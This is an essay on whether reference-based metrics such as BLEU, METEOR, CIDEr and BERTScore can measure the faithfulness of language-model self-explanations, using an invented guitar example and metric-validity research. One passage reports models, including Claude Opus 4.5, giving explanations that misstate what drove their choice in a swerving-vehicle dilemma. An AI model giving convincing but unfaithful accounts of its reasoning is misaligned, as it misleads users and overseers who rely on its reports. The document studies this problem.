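# Can Similarity to Reference Explanations Measure Whether a Model's Explanations Are Faithful?

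## Plausible and faithful explanations

A language model asked whether a film review is positive can answer and then explain why. Researchers who want to grade such explanations often compare them with ones that people wrote for the same questions, usually with a formula such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation, or CIDEr, which comes from image captioning. These formulas are fast and always give the same texts the same score, but it is less clear what the score measures. An explanation can be good because it convinces the reader or because it states what actually produced the answer, and it can do one without doing the other.

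### Explanations that models write

A self-explanation is a text in which a model states the reasons for its own answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, chose the name because the same model supplies both the answer and the justification, whereas in earlier work a separate model or algorithm usually produced the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes highlights, which mark the input words that mattered most, from natural language explanations in free text and from chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step working written out before the answer. BLEU and similar metrics apply to the last two, which are running text.

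A model can give its explanation after its answer or before it. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built both versions in *e-SNLI*, using the small neural networks of the time. Their networks did natural language inference, which means deciding how a sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another sentence that is assumed to be true, the premise. The hypothesis can follow from the premise (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or be left undecided by it (neutral).

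In the answer-first version, the network turns the sentence pair into one long vector of numbers. A classifier reads the vector and picks a label. A text generator reads the same vector, with the label in front, and writes an explanation. In the explanation-first version, one network writes an explanation from the sentence pair, and another picks the label from the explanation alone. This version was slightly less accurate, with about 82% of labels right against 84% for answer-first, but its explanations were much better. Grading by hand, Camburu and colleagues judged 35% of the answer-first explanations correct, against 50% of the explanation-first ones, or 64% when the generator could look back at individual words of the input.

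Whether a model explains itself before or after answering matters if one wants its real reasons. An explanation produced after the answer cannot have caused it, so it is at best an accurate report. One produced first can be part of the cause, and in the explanation-first design it has to be, because the labelling network's only input is the explanation. We still don't know how the other network arrived at that explanation. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) notes that the chain of thought of today's chat models can count as an explanation, but these models still have the question in their input when they produce the answer, so the answer need not depend on the steps.

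### Explanations that people write

To score a self-explanation by similarity, researchers compare the model's text, called the candidate explanation, with a reference explanation. Most references come from people. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of textual explanations and found that more than 90% of them relied on human annotation. Researchers use these datasets to supplement training data, to teach models to explain themselves, and to evaluate the explanations that models write.

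The largest free-text collection in that review is e-SNLI, which Camburu and colleagues made for their experiments. It adds explanations to the roughly 570,000 sentence pairs of SNLI, an inference dataset from Stanford. Crowd workers saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label. They highlighted the words they thought essential, then wrote an explanation using those words. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the premise and walks away empty-handed in the hypothesis. The worker explained the contradiction by pointing out that holding a stick means using one's hands. Each training pair got one explanation, and each validation or test pair got three. Camburu and colleagues sent 11% of the collection back for rewriting because workers had filled in empty templates ("Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]"), and they put the final error rate at just under 10%.

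VQA-X does something similar for questions about photographs. Its annotators saw an image, a question and an answer, and wrote the clause that would follow the word "because" (*Attentive Explanations*, 2017). For example, the people in one photograph can arrest someone because they are Vancouver police. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) call these clauses "ground truth" and score their own model's explanations by similarity to them, using BLEU, CIDEr and three other metrics.

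Crowd workers wrote the questions, answers and rationales for VCR, a set of 290,000 questions about stills from films. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) explains that the task is multiple choice, with four rationales to pick from, because the metrics of the day often scored incorrect machine-written text above correct human-written text.

In all three datasets, the workers explained why an answer is correct, and their task did not involve any model's answer. A self-explanation should instead explain why a particular model gave the answer it did.

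### What the two words mean

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Some authors call plausibility "persuasiveness" or "trustworthiness", but they draw the same distinction.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, use plausibility a little more broadly, to include how well an explanation fits human reasoning. Closeness to a human explanation then seems a natural measure of plausibility, and they report that researchers commonly use it as one. Wiegreffe and Marasović likewise list plausibility, not faithfulness, as the property that agreement with human explanations is meant to evaluate.

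Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, illustrate faithfulness with a heatmap laid over an image to show which parts a model relied on. If the model did not use those parts, the heatmap is unfaithful, however sensible they look to a viewer. (In research on summarization, "faithful" instead means that a summary says only what its source text supports.) Madsen and colleagues are careful to distinguish faithfulness from truth about the world. A model can get an answer wrong and still explain faithfully how it got there.

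Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies, so a strict test will always find some input where the explanation doesn't match what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, instead of looking for single counterexamples.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but has little to do with how the model works, the judge may act on reasons that the model never used. They think this may be the worst case of all. An unconvincing explanation would at least have put the judge on guard. They add that this can easily happen, since a text generator trained on human explanations will learn to produce plausible ones, with no guarantee that they are faithful.

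### The guitarist and the word "nobody"

An invented example illustrates the difference. A model receives the premise "A woman plays guitar on stage" and the hypothesis "Nobody is playing music". It correctly answers "contradiction", but only because the hypothesis contains the word "nobody". If the premise were "The stage is silent and empty", the model would still answer "contradiction", although the hypothesis would then be true.

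The reference explanation, from a human annotator, is "A woman playing guitar is playing music". Now take three candidates that the model might write:

- **A:** "The woman playing guitar is playing music."
- **B:** "The hypothesis contains the word nobody."
- **C:** "A woman playing guitar is not playing music."

Candidate A is what a sensible person would say, but it is unfaithful because the guitar played no part in the answer. Candidate B names the actual cause. An engineer who knew the training data might well believe it, but it doesn't explain why the two sentences clash, since plenty of sentences containing "nobody" are true. Candidate C is false, and if it were true it would count against the model's answer.

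An explanation that is both plausible and faithful requires a different model, one that compares the two sentences and bases its answer on the fact that playing guitar is a way of playing music. If that model outputs sentence A, the explanation is faithful.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | A, from a model that compares the sentences | A, from the model that reacts to "nobody" |
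| **Implausible** | B, from the model that reacts to "nobody" | C, from the model that reacts to "nobody" |

### Do models really do this?

A model that ignores the premise is fairly realistic for SNLI because of how people made the dataset. Crowd workers saw a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A quick way to write a false sentence is to negate something.

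In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without their premises. It got 67% of the labels right, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34%. The e-SNLI paper cites this result and gives "nobody" as an example of a word that appears mostly in contradictions. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently reached 69% with a neural network. In their word counts, "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in a contradiction.

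The problem persists in later work. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) report that the language model BERT predicted 72% of SNLI labels correctly from the hypothesis alone. When GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral wrote the hypotheses instead of crowd workers, accuracy rose to between 86% and 96%. In their larger sample of SNLI, "nobody" appears 592 times in about 134,000 training pairs, and 93% of those occurrences are in contradictions. The cue is very reliable but rare, so a classifier that gets two thirds of the labels right must be using many others like it.

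All these classifiers were given only the hypothesis, but models that are also given the premise often seem to use the same shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs that it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences scored 93% on the first group and 73% on the second.

In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) removed one word at a time from the input to an ordinary SNLI model and measured how far support for the prediction fell, where support is the share of similar training examples with the predicted label. "Nobody" was the most important word every time it appeared in a contradiction example, which is very nearly the invented case. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that a negation in only one of the two sentences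 pushes InferSent towards "contradiction". Camburu and colleagues built their explaining networks on the InferSent architecture.

A model with such a shortcut could still write something as sensible as candidate A if it also had the premise. Camburu and colleagues tested a network that was given only the hypothesis. On the first 100 test examples, it got 66 labels right but only about 7 explanations. They conclude that surface cues help far less with explanations than with labels, which is fair for a network without the premise. But their answer-first network is given the premise too, and its classifier and text generator both use the same vector. Nothing in the design makes them rely on the same part of that vector, so the label can depend on "nobody" while the explanation depends on the guitar.

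These are small networks from 2018 and 2019, so current models need to be considered separately. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that every tested model's explanations of its own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. So the explanations contain information about how the models decide. But the study also includes a dilemma in which a vehicle may swerve to spare pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, one model made a choice that its own explanation had ruled out, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question.

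A good score for self-explanations would therefore have to distinguish between the cells of the table. Scoring by similarity to a reference takes almost no effort once the annotators have finished, and anyone can reproduce the result. But in the guitar case, A and C share nearly all their words with the reference, while B, the only candidate that states the model's real reason, shares none. Do reference scores track plausibility or faithfulness?

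## How similarity to a reference is computed

A reference-based metric scores a candidate explanation against one or more reference explanations. BLEU and ROUGE count only identical words as matches, METEOR also accepts synonyms, and BERTScore compares vectors. The guitar example is short enough to score by hand. The calculations below use the reference "a woman playing guitar is playing music", in lower case and without the full stop.

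### BLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed this metric in *BLEU* (2002) because human grading of translations could take months. They assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one.

BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Its main ingredient is precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Plain precision is easy to fool. Papineni and colleagues give the candidate "the the the the the the the" and the reference "The cat is on the mat". All seven candidate words occur in the reference, so precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips each count at the largest number of times the n-gram occurs in any one reference. "The" occurs twice there, so the clipped precision is 2/7. In general:

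$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g}\min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in candidate},\ \text{highest count of } g \text{ in any one reference}\big)}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in candidate}}$$

The sum runs over the distinct n-grams *g* in the candidate. Single-word precision mostly measures whether the content is there, and precision on longer n-grams measures whether the text is fluent. BLEU usually takes the geometric mean of the precisions for *n* = 1 to 4, because precision falls steeply as n-grams get longer and single words would count for too much in an arithmetic mean.

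Very short candidates are another problem. The candidate "of the" has perfect precision against any reference that contains the phrase. BLEU handles this with a brevity penalty, where *c* is the length of the candidate and *r* the length of the closest reference:

$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c > r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{BLEU-4} = \text{BP}\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

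The three candidates from the guitar case come out as follows:

| Candidate | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** "the woman playing guitar is playing music" | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 0.81 |
| **B:** "the hypothesis contains the word nobody" | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0/3 | 0 |
| **C:** "a woman playing guitar is not playing music" | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 0.59 |

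A starts with "the" instead of "a", so one of its n-grams of each length doesn't match the reference. Its four precisions multiply to 3/7, and the fourth root of that is 0.81. In C, the word "not" prevents one single word, two pairs, three triples and three runs of four from matching. The product of its precisions is 1/8, and the fourth root is 0.59. Neither A nor C is shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1 and these are their final scores. C gets almost three quarters of A's score even though it is false, while B scores 0 even though it is faithful.

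The same thing happens in translation. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) gives a French sentence whose reference translation begins "The grapefruit is my most loved fruit". One candidate translation matches the reference except that it calls the grapefruit "my most expensive fruit". Another keeps the meaning but uses the words "favorite" and "beloved". With one reference and the same lower-casing as above, the wrong translation gets a BLEU-4 of 0.78 and the right one gets 0.29.

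Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score a whole test set rather than single sentences. They add up the clipped counts over the whole set before dividing, and they expect errors on individual sentences to cancel out when systems are compared. This works if the errors are roughly random, but a model that regularly writes explanations like B will also score close to zero over the whole test set.

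### ROUGE and METEOR

BLEU measures how much of the candidate is in the reference. Lin turned this around for summaries, where the worry is that the machine has left something out. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, defines ROUGE-N as recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{number of reference } n\text{-grams matched in candidate}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in reference}}$$

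ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS) instead, the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. For a reference of *m* words and a candidate of *n* words:

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

When β = 1, recall and precision count equally, and when β is very large, only recall counts. Lin's example shows why word order matters. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because the only word pair each shares with the reference is "the gunman". ROUGE-L gives the first sentence 0.75 and the second 0.5. When there are several references, ROUGE compares the candidate with each one and keeps the highest score.

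Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, set out to fix several weaknesses of BLEU. One is the missing recall. Another is the geometric mean, which makes a whole sentence score zero as soon as one of its four precisions is zero. METEOR pairs up single words in three passes. It first pairs identical words, then words with the same stem ("computers" and "computer"), then synonyms listed in WordNet, a dictionary database. It combines precision *P* and recall *R* with most of the weight on recall, and then subtracts a penalty for broken word order:

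$$F = \frac{10\,P\,R}{R+9P}, \qquad \text{METEOR} = F\cdot\left(1-0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matched words}}\right)^3\right)$$

A chunk is a stretch of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. Candidate C matches all seven words of the reference in two chunks, "a woman playing guitar is" and "playing music". Its precision is 7/8 and its recall is 1, so *F* is 0.986, and the penalty reduces the score to 0.97.

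| Metric | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.86 | 0 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| ROUGE-L (β = 1) | 0.86 | 0 | 0.93 |
| METEOR (2005) | 0.86 | 0 | 0.97 |

So these metrics favor the false sentence even more than BLEU does. C contains the entire reference in order, with "not" inserted. Recall doesn't count insertions, so the "not" lowers C's score little or not at all, while A gets the full penalty for writing "the" where the annotator wrote "a".

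Later versions of METEOR reduce the effect of A's article on the score. *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) describes a formula that also matches paraphrases of several words and, for English, gives content words three times the weight of function words. The formula treats any word that makes up more than one in a thousand words of a large text collection as a function word. This almost certainly includes "not", so the formula also reduces the effect of C's negation.

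### CIDEr and SPICE

Both of these metrics come from image captioning. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, in *CIDEr*, wanted to measure how close a caption is to the way most people describe the image. They first reduce words to their stems, so that "fishes" and "fishing" both become "fish". Then they give every n-gram a weight that is high if it is frequent in the sentence and rare in the dataset. For an n-gram *k* in a sentence *s*:

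$$g_k(s) = \frac{\text{count of } k \text{ in } s}{\text{count of all } n\text{-grams in } s}\cdot\log\frac{\text{number of images}}{\text{number of images with } k \text{ in some reference}}$$

For explanations, a question or a sentence pair takes the place of each image. A word that occurs in the references for every item has a weight of zero, because log 1 = 0. For a word found in the references for 100 of 10,000 items, the logarithm is log 100, or about 4.6. Filler words therefore add little to a candidate's score, even if the candidate repeats them.

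The weights for all n-grams of one length form a vector. CIDEr takes the cosine of the angle between the candidate's vector and each reference's vector, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they have no n-gram in common. It averages over the *m* references and over the four lengths:

$$\text{CIDEr}(c) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(g^n(c),\,g^n(s_j)\big)$$

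The guitar case has no CIDEr score on its own, because every weight is zero in a dataset with a single item. Since the weights depend on the dataset, the same two texts can get different scores in different datasets. In a large dataset, the swap of "a" for "the" would lower A's single-word score only slightly, but the pair "the woman" would still fail to match. B would score zero regardless of the weights.

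ROUGE and METEOR keep a candidate's best match among the references, whereas CIDEr averages across all of them, so it favours a candidate that resembles every reference a little over one that copies the most unusual reference. Vedantam and colleagues intended this. They observe that "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like", and they chose to measure what is human-like.

*SPICE* (2016) drops n-grams altogether. A parser turns each caption into a scene graph, a small network of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. SPICE then breaks the graph into separate facts, called tuples. Done by hand, the guitar reference gives five: (woman), (guitar), (music), (woman, play, guitar) and (woman, play, music). The score is the F1, or harmonic mean, of precision and recall over these facts, as *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022) writes out:

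$$P = \frac{\text{matching tuples}}{\text{tuples in candidate}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{matching tuples}}{\text{tuples in references}}, \qquad \text{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Two tuples match if their words have the same dictionary form or are WordNet synonyms. SPICE needs no word statistics from the dataset. Rephrasing a sentence doesn't lower its score if the facts stay the same. Candidate A would get a perfect score. C might too, because a graph made of objects, attributes and relations has no obvious place for "not". If the parser drops the negation, C's five facts are the same as the reference's.

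The score depends heavily on that parser. *Video Description* (2018) gives the example "white dog swimming through river", where the score drops sharply if the parser takes "swimming" for an object and "dog" for an attribute. Explanations are probably harder to parse than captions. A typical e-SNLI explanation is that someone can't do two things at once, which is a claim about what is possible, not a description of a scene.

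### Metrics that use language models

Synonym lists cover only the words that somebody put in them. *BERTScore* (2019) uses the language model BERT instead, which turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. "Strumming" and "playing" can then count as close without any list. BERTScore pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, measured by cosine. With reference tokens $x_i$ and candidate tokens $\hat{x}_j$, all scaled to length 1:

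$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,x_i^{\top}\hat{x}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,x_i^{\top}\hat{x}_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In an example with invented similarities, the reference is "playing guitar" and the candidate is "strumming a guitar". If "playing" is closest to "strumming" at 0.80, and "guitar" matches "guitar" at 0.95, recall is the average, 0.875. Precision averages over the candidate's words, which include "a". If the closest match for "a" has a similarity of 0.50, precision is 0.75 and *F* is 0.81. BLEU-2, which counts matching single words and pairs of adjacent words, would be zero because the texts have no pair in common.

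*Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (2024) describes two optional refinements. One weights each token by its rarity, much as CIDEr does. The other rescales the result to (*R* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is a baseline, roughly the score of two unrelated sentences. Every token is matched to the nearest token in the other text, however distant, so without rescaling, unrelated texts score well above zero and even candidate B would appear to have something in common with the reference. C would probably score well either way, because it contains a nearly identical counterpart for each word of the reference.

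BLEURT uses a trained model instead of a fixed matching rule. BERT takes the candidate and reference together and produces one vector *v* for the pair, and the score is a weighted sum of its entries, *w* · *v* + *b*. Training adjusts the weights, and BERT itself, until the scores come close to ratings that people gave to machine translations. *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) describes an earlier stage of training, on randomly altered Wikipedia sentences, which uses BLEU and ROUGE among its training signals. BLEURT can learn that a single "not" ruins a translation if the raters scored such translations low. But nobody can check the score by hand, and it has no natural zero. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (Schuff, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports average BLEURT scores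 between −0.87 and −0.51 (higher is better) for eleven systems that explain e-SNLI labels.

The most flexible option is to give both texts to a general language model and ask for a grade, for example from 1 to 5. The prompt can include the original question and a list of criteria. The score can be the grade the model outputs or the average Σ *s* · *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability the model assigns to grade *s*. The average gives finer distinctions. A capable judge should recognise paraphrases and detect that C contradicts the reference, which no overlap metric can do reliably. If it is instructed to grade agreement with the reference, it should still give B a low grade, because B offers a different reason from the annotator's.

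### Highlighted words

Researchers score highlights against a human rationale, the words that annotators marked as evidence for the correct label. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, use a measure of this kind from ERASER, a benchmark for such explanations. They split the input into tokens and check for each one whether the model marked it and whether the annotator did:

$$P = \frac{\text{tokens marked by both}}{\text{tokens marked by model}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{tokens marked by both}}{\text{tokens marked by annotator}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

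Suppose an annotator marks "plays" and "guitar" in the premise and "nobody" in the hypothesis. For the model that reacts only to "nobody", a faithful explanation would mark just that word, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. An explanation that instead marked "plays" and "guitar", which had no effect on the model's answer, would also have a precision of 1, but its recall would be 2/3 and its F1 would be 0.8. The unfaithful explanation still scores higher, even though synonyms and paraphrases are no longer a problem because all the words come from the same input.

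We also shouldn't expect a perfect F1 from a person. In *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), annotators marked matching phrases in SNLI sentence pairs and said how each pair of phrases was related. When scored against each other, the annotators had an F1 of about 85 out of 100 for entailment but only 55 for neutral.

### Tokenisation and the number of references

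Even with the formula fixed, other choices can change the score. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, points out that BLEU is a family of metrics with different settings. One setting is tokenisation, the rule for splitting text into units. If the full stop counts as a unit, candidate A shares one more unit with its reference, and its score rises from 0.81 to 0.84.

Another setting, smoothing, replaces zero counts with small numbers so that one missing n-gram length doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. If the full stop is counted, it is B's only match. A common kind of smoothing replaces the three remaining zero counts with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which gives B a score of 0.06.

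Post scored the output of one translation system under several common BLEU settings, for twelve language directions. The scores differed by about one point on average and by as much as 1.8, on BLEU's usual 0 to 100 scale. To address this, he proposed SacreBLEU, a program that does the tokenisation itself and prints its settings next to the score.

For e-SNLI the difference can be much larger. Narang and colleagues trained WT5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model, to write an explanation after each label, and reported a SacreBLEU score of 33.7. Schuff and colleagues scored the same explanations with a different BLEU implementation and got 29.0. Narang and colleagues list their 33.7 next to 27.6 for the best earlier system, by Camburu and colleagues. If the older figure came from a program more like the one Schuff and colleagues used, the real improvement is closer to one point than to six.

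Adding references raises BLEU, because an n-gram counts if it occurs in any of them. If a second annotator had written "the woman makes music with a guitar", Candidate A's opening words, "the woman", would also match, and its score would rise to 0.88. Papineni and colleagues found that a human translator scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four.

Researchers don't agree on how many of the three explanations per e-SNLI test pair to use. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) uses the first, and *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) follows Camburu and colleagues in using the first two. Wu and colleagues computed scores with two and with three, for their own model and for NILE, an earlier system that drafts an explanation for every possible label:

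| | BLEU, 2 references | BLEU, 3 references | SacreBLEU, 2 references | SacreBLEU, 3 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILE | 28.6 | 37.7 | 32.5 | 41.8 |
| Wu and colleagues' model | 29.9 | 38.3 | 34.0 | 42.6 |

NILE's score moves by 13 points across the row. Wu and colleagues report that adding their method to a network improves its score by about 2 points. All the systems they tested rank in the same order in each column, so it is reasonable to compare systems that one team scored in one way. Comparing numbers from different papers is of little use unless the settings match.

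CIDEr needs many references to show what most people would write. Vedantam and colleagues collected 50 captions per image because they found five too few. The e-SNLI dataset has only three explanations per pair.

### The explained model is not an input

The newer metrics fix real faults. METEOR and SPICE match synonyms, CIDEr gives filler words less weight, BERTScore and BLEURT can recognise a paraphrase, and a good language-model judge can catch a stray "not". They all compute a score from the candidate and the references. As Sai and colleagues note, some metrics also use the system's input, which here would be the premise and the hypothesis. A language-model judge can also be given the predicted label. But none of these metrics has access to the model whose answer the candidate is supposed to explain.

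The model that reacts to "nobody" therefore gets the same score for sentence A as the model that compares the two sentences. Telling them apart would require running both on a changed premise, but BLEU and the other scores don't involve running either model again.

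## What makes a metric valid, and the record in translation and captioning

A metric that never runs the explained model could still be a useful measure of faithfulness if its scores rise and fall with faithfulness in practice. In the 1950s, psychologists worked out how to check this for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

A score is valid if it measures the property that people use it to measure. A bathroom scale is easy to check by putting a known weight on it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with properties that have no such standard to check against. They advised researchers to specify how the property should relate to things they can observe, and then to check whether the test scores show those relations.

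*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned this into two requirements. A score should agree with other measures of the same property, preferably ones that work differently (convergent validity). It should not agree too closely with measures of different properties (discriminant validity). To check both at once, researchers measure at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations.

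The second requirement is needed because two measures can agree for the wrong reason. A history quiz and a history essay may give students similar marks mainly because students who read and write well do better on both.

For explanations, the two properties are plausibility and faithfulness. A valid faithfulness score should agree with tests that change the input and check how the model's answer changes, and it should agree with those tests more closely than with ratings of how convincing the explanations are. METEOR tracked neither property in the guitar case, but one invented example doesn't show how a metric behaves over thousands of texts. We need studies that compare scores with an independent measure, and most of those come from translation and image captioning.

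### Surrogate endpoints

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) compares BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medicine. A trial of an AIDS drug might measure the amount of virus in patients' blood instead of waiting to see whether they live longer or better. This saves years, but it only makes sense if earlier studies have shown that the amount of virus predicts how patients fare. BLEU counts shared words, which don't matter in themselves, so it needs the same kind of support from studies that score texts or systems with BLEU, evaluate them directly, and correlate the results.

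Reiter takes his cut-offs for the strength of a correlation from work on surrogate endpoints in cancer trials, which took them from a German institute that assesses medical treatments. He calls a correlation high if it is at least 0.85, medium if it is between 0.70 and 0.85, and low if it is below 0.70, and he adds a separate category for negative correlations. The institute gives weight to a surrogate only if reliable studies find a medium or high correlation. Even a correlation of 0.70 leaves about half of the variance in the outcome unexplained.

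### Single texts and whole systems

There are two ways to compute such a correlation. Text-level correlation pairs the metric's score for each text with its human rating. System-level correlation first averages the scores and the ratings over each system's texts, then correlates the averages across systems.

The two can differ enormously for the same metric. Suppose that human ratings capture quality exactly, and that the metric's score is quality plus two kinds of error. One is random and differs from text to text. The other is a bias for or against a particular system, which affects all of its texts equally. If quality and both errors are independent, with variances $V_q$, $V_e$ and $V_b$, the correlation is

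$$r = \sqrt{\frac{V_q}{V_q + V_b + V_e}}$$

A metric that is nearly useless on a single text can rank systems almost perfectly if its errors are random, because averaging over many texts shrinks them. In an invented example, a metric has no bias and a random error variance of 45. Text quality has a variance of 5, of which 1 comes from differences between systems and 4 from differences among the texts of one system. The correlation between metric scores and quality is √(5/50), or 0.32, for single texts. Averaging over 1,000 texts per system reduces the random error variance to 0.045 and almost eliminates the differences within a system, so the system-level correlation is about √(1/1.045), or 0.98.

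Bias doesn't average out. If we add a bias with a variance of 1, the text-level correlation falls only from 0.32 to 0.31, but the system-level correlation falls from 0.98 to 0.70. A model that often writes explanations like sentence B gets low scores because of this kind of bias.

Which level matters depends on how the metric is used. A researcher who wants to know which of two models explains itself better needs a metric that is valid at the system level. The judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example has one defendant and one explanation, and so needs a metric that is valid at the text level.

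### BLEU in 34 papers

In June 2017, Reiter searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language processing. He used fixed search terms and criteria so that he could not pick the studies he liked. Each study had to report a correlation between standard BLEU and a human evaluation, over at least five systems or five texts. He found 284 correlations in 34 papers.

For translation, most system-level correlations were medium or high, while text-level correlations were poor. For other systems that generate text, the correlations were poor at both levels. Reiter concludes that the evidence supports using BLEU as Papineni and colleagues intended, to help developers of translation systems quickly sort good ideas from bad ones. It does not support using BLEU to judge individual texts, for work outside translation, or as the main evidence in a paper that one method beats another. Scoring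 self-explanations with BLEU is outside translation, and researchers often do it to show that one method beats another.

Even within translation, the correlations varied a lot. WMT, a yearly conference with contests for translation systems, reported how well BLEU agreed with human rankings of systems that translate news between German and English:

| Year | German to English | English to German |
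|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2010 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2011 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The languages, the kind of text and the kind of human judgment stayed the same, yet the German-to-English correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.90. Some of this variation is probably chance, since each figure is calculated from a limited number of systems, and the contests also switched correlation coefficients in 2014. Still, a surrogate has to predict the outcome in a new setting, and someone using the 2013 results to predict the 2014 result for English to German would have been badly wrong. Moving from news translation to explanations of a model's answers is a much bigger change than moving from one year to the next.

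The human evaluations in these studies were fairly weak. Nearly all of them asked paid raters, crowd workers or the researchers for opinions. Only one of the 34 papers compared system-level BLEU with how well people performed a task using the texts, and the correlations it found were all low or negative. None of the papers looked at real users. The field had therefore mostly checked BLEU, a surrogate measure, against human opinion, which is also a surrogate.

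### Image captions

Captioning is closer to explanation than translation is, because two good captions of one photograph can have little in common. Elliott and Keller (2014), in *Comparing Automatic Evaluation Measures for Image Description*, measured text-level correlations on two datasets. In Flickr8K, a retrieval model picked human-written sentences for 1,000 photographs, and three experts rated from 1 to 4 how correctly each sentence described its photograph. In the other dataset, a program described 101 photographs by filling in templates, and crowd workers rated the descriptions from 1 to 5.

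METEOR did best on both, at 0.52 on Flickr8K and 0.23 on the machine-written descriptions. BLEU on single words, which captioning papers commonly reported at the time, reached 0.35 and 0.10. Elliott and Keller suggest that the figures for the second dataset may be lower because it is smaller or because a machine wrote its sentences. If machine writing is the cause, these metrics would probably also do worse on self-explanations, which machines always write.

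They also show how a good caption can score poorly. Experts gave "A man is attempting a stunt with a bicycle" the top rating, but it got a low METEOR score because the reference called the man a "Bmx biker" who jumps off a ramp. Another candidate described the officials in a photograph of a football match, while the reference described a player. Explanations have the same problem, since an answer can have several good reasons and an annotator usually writes down only one.

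Elliott and Keller found that metrics partly tracked correctness, but no metric correlated significantly with crowd workers' ratings of grammar. They contrast this with a 2009 study of computer-written weather forecasts by Reiter and Belz, in which metrics correlated with ratings of fluency but not with ratings of accuracy. A researcher who had validated a metric on "quality" in general would not know whether to expect it to track correctness or fluency.

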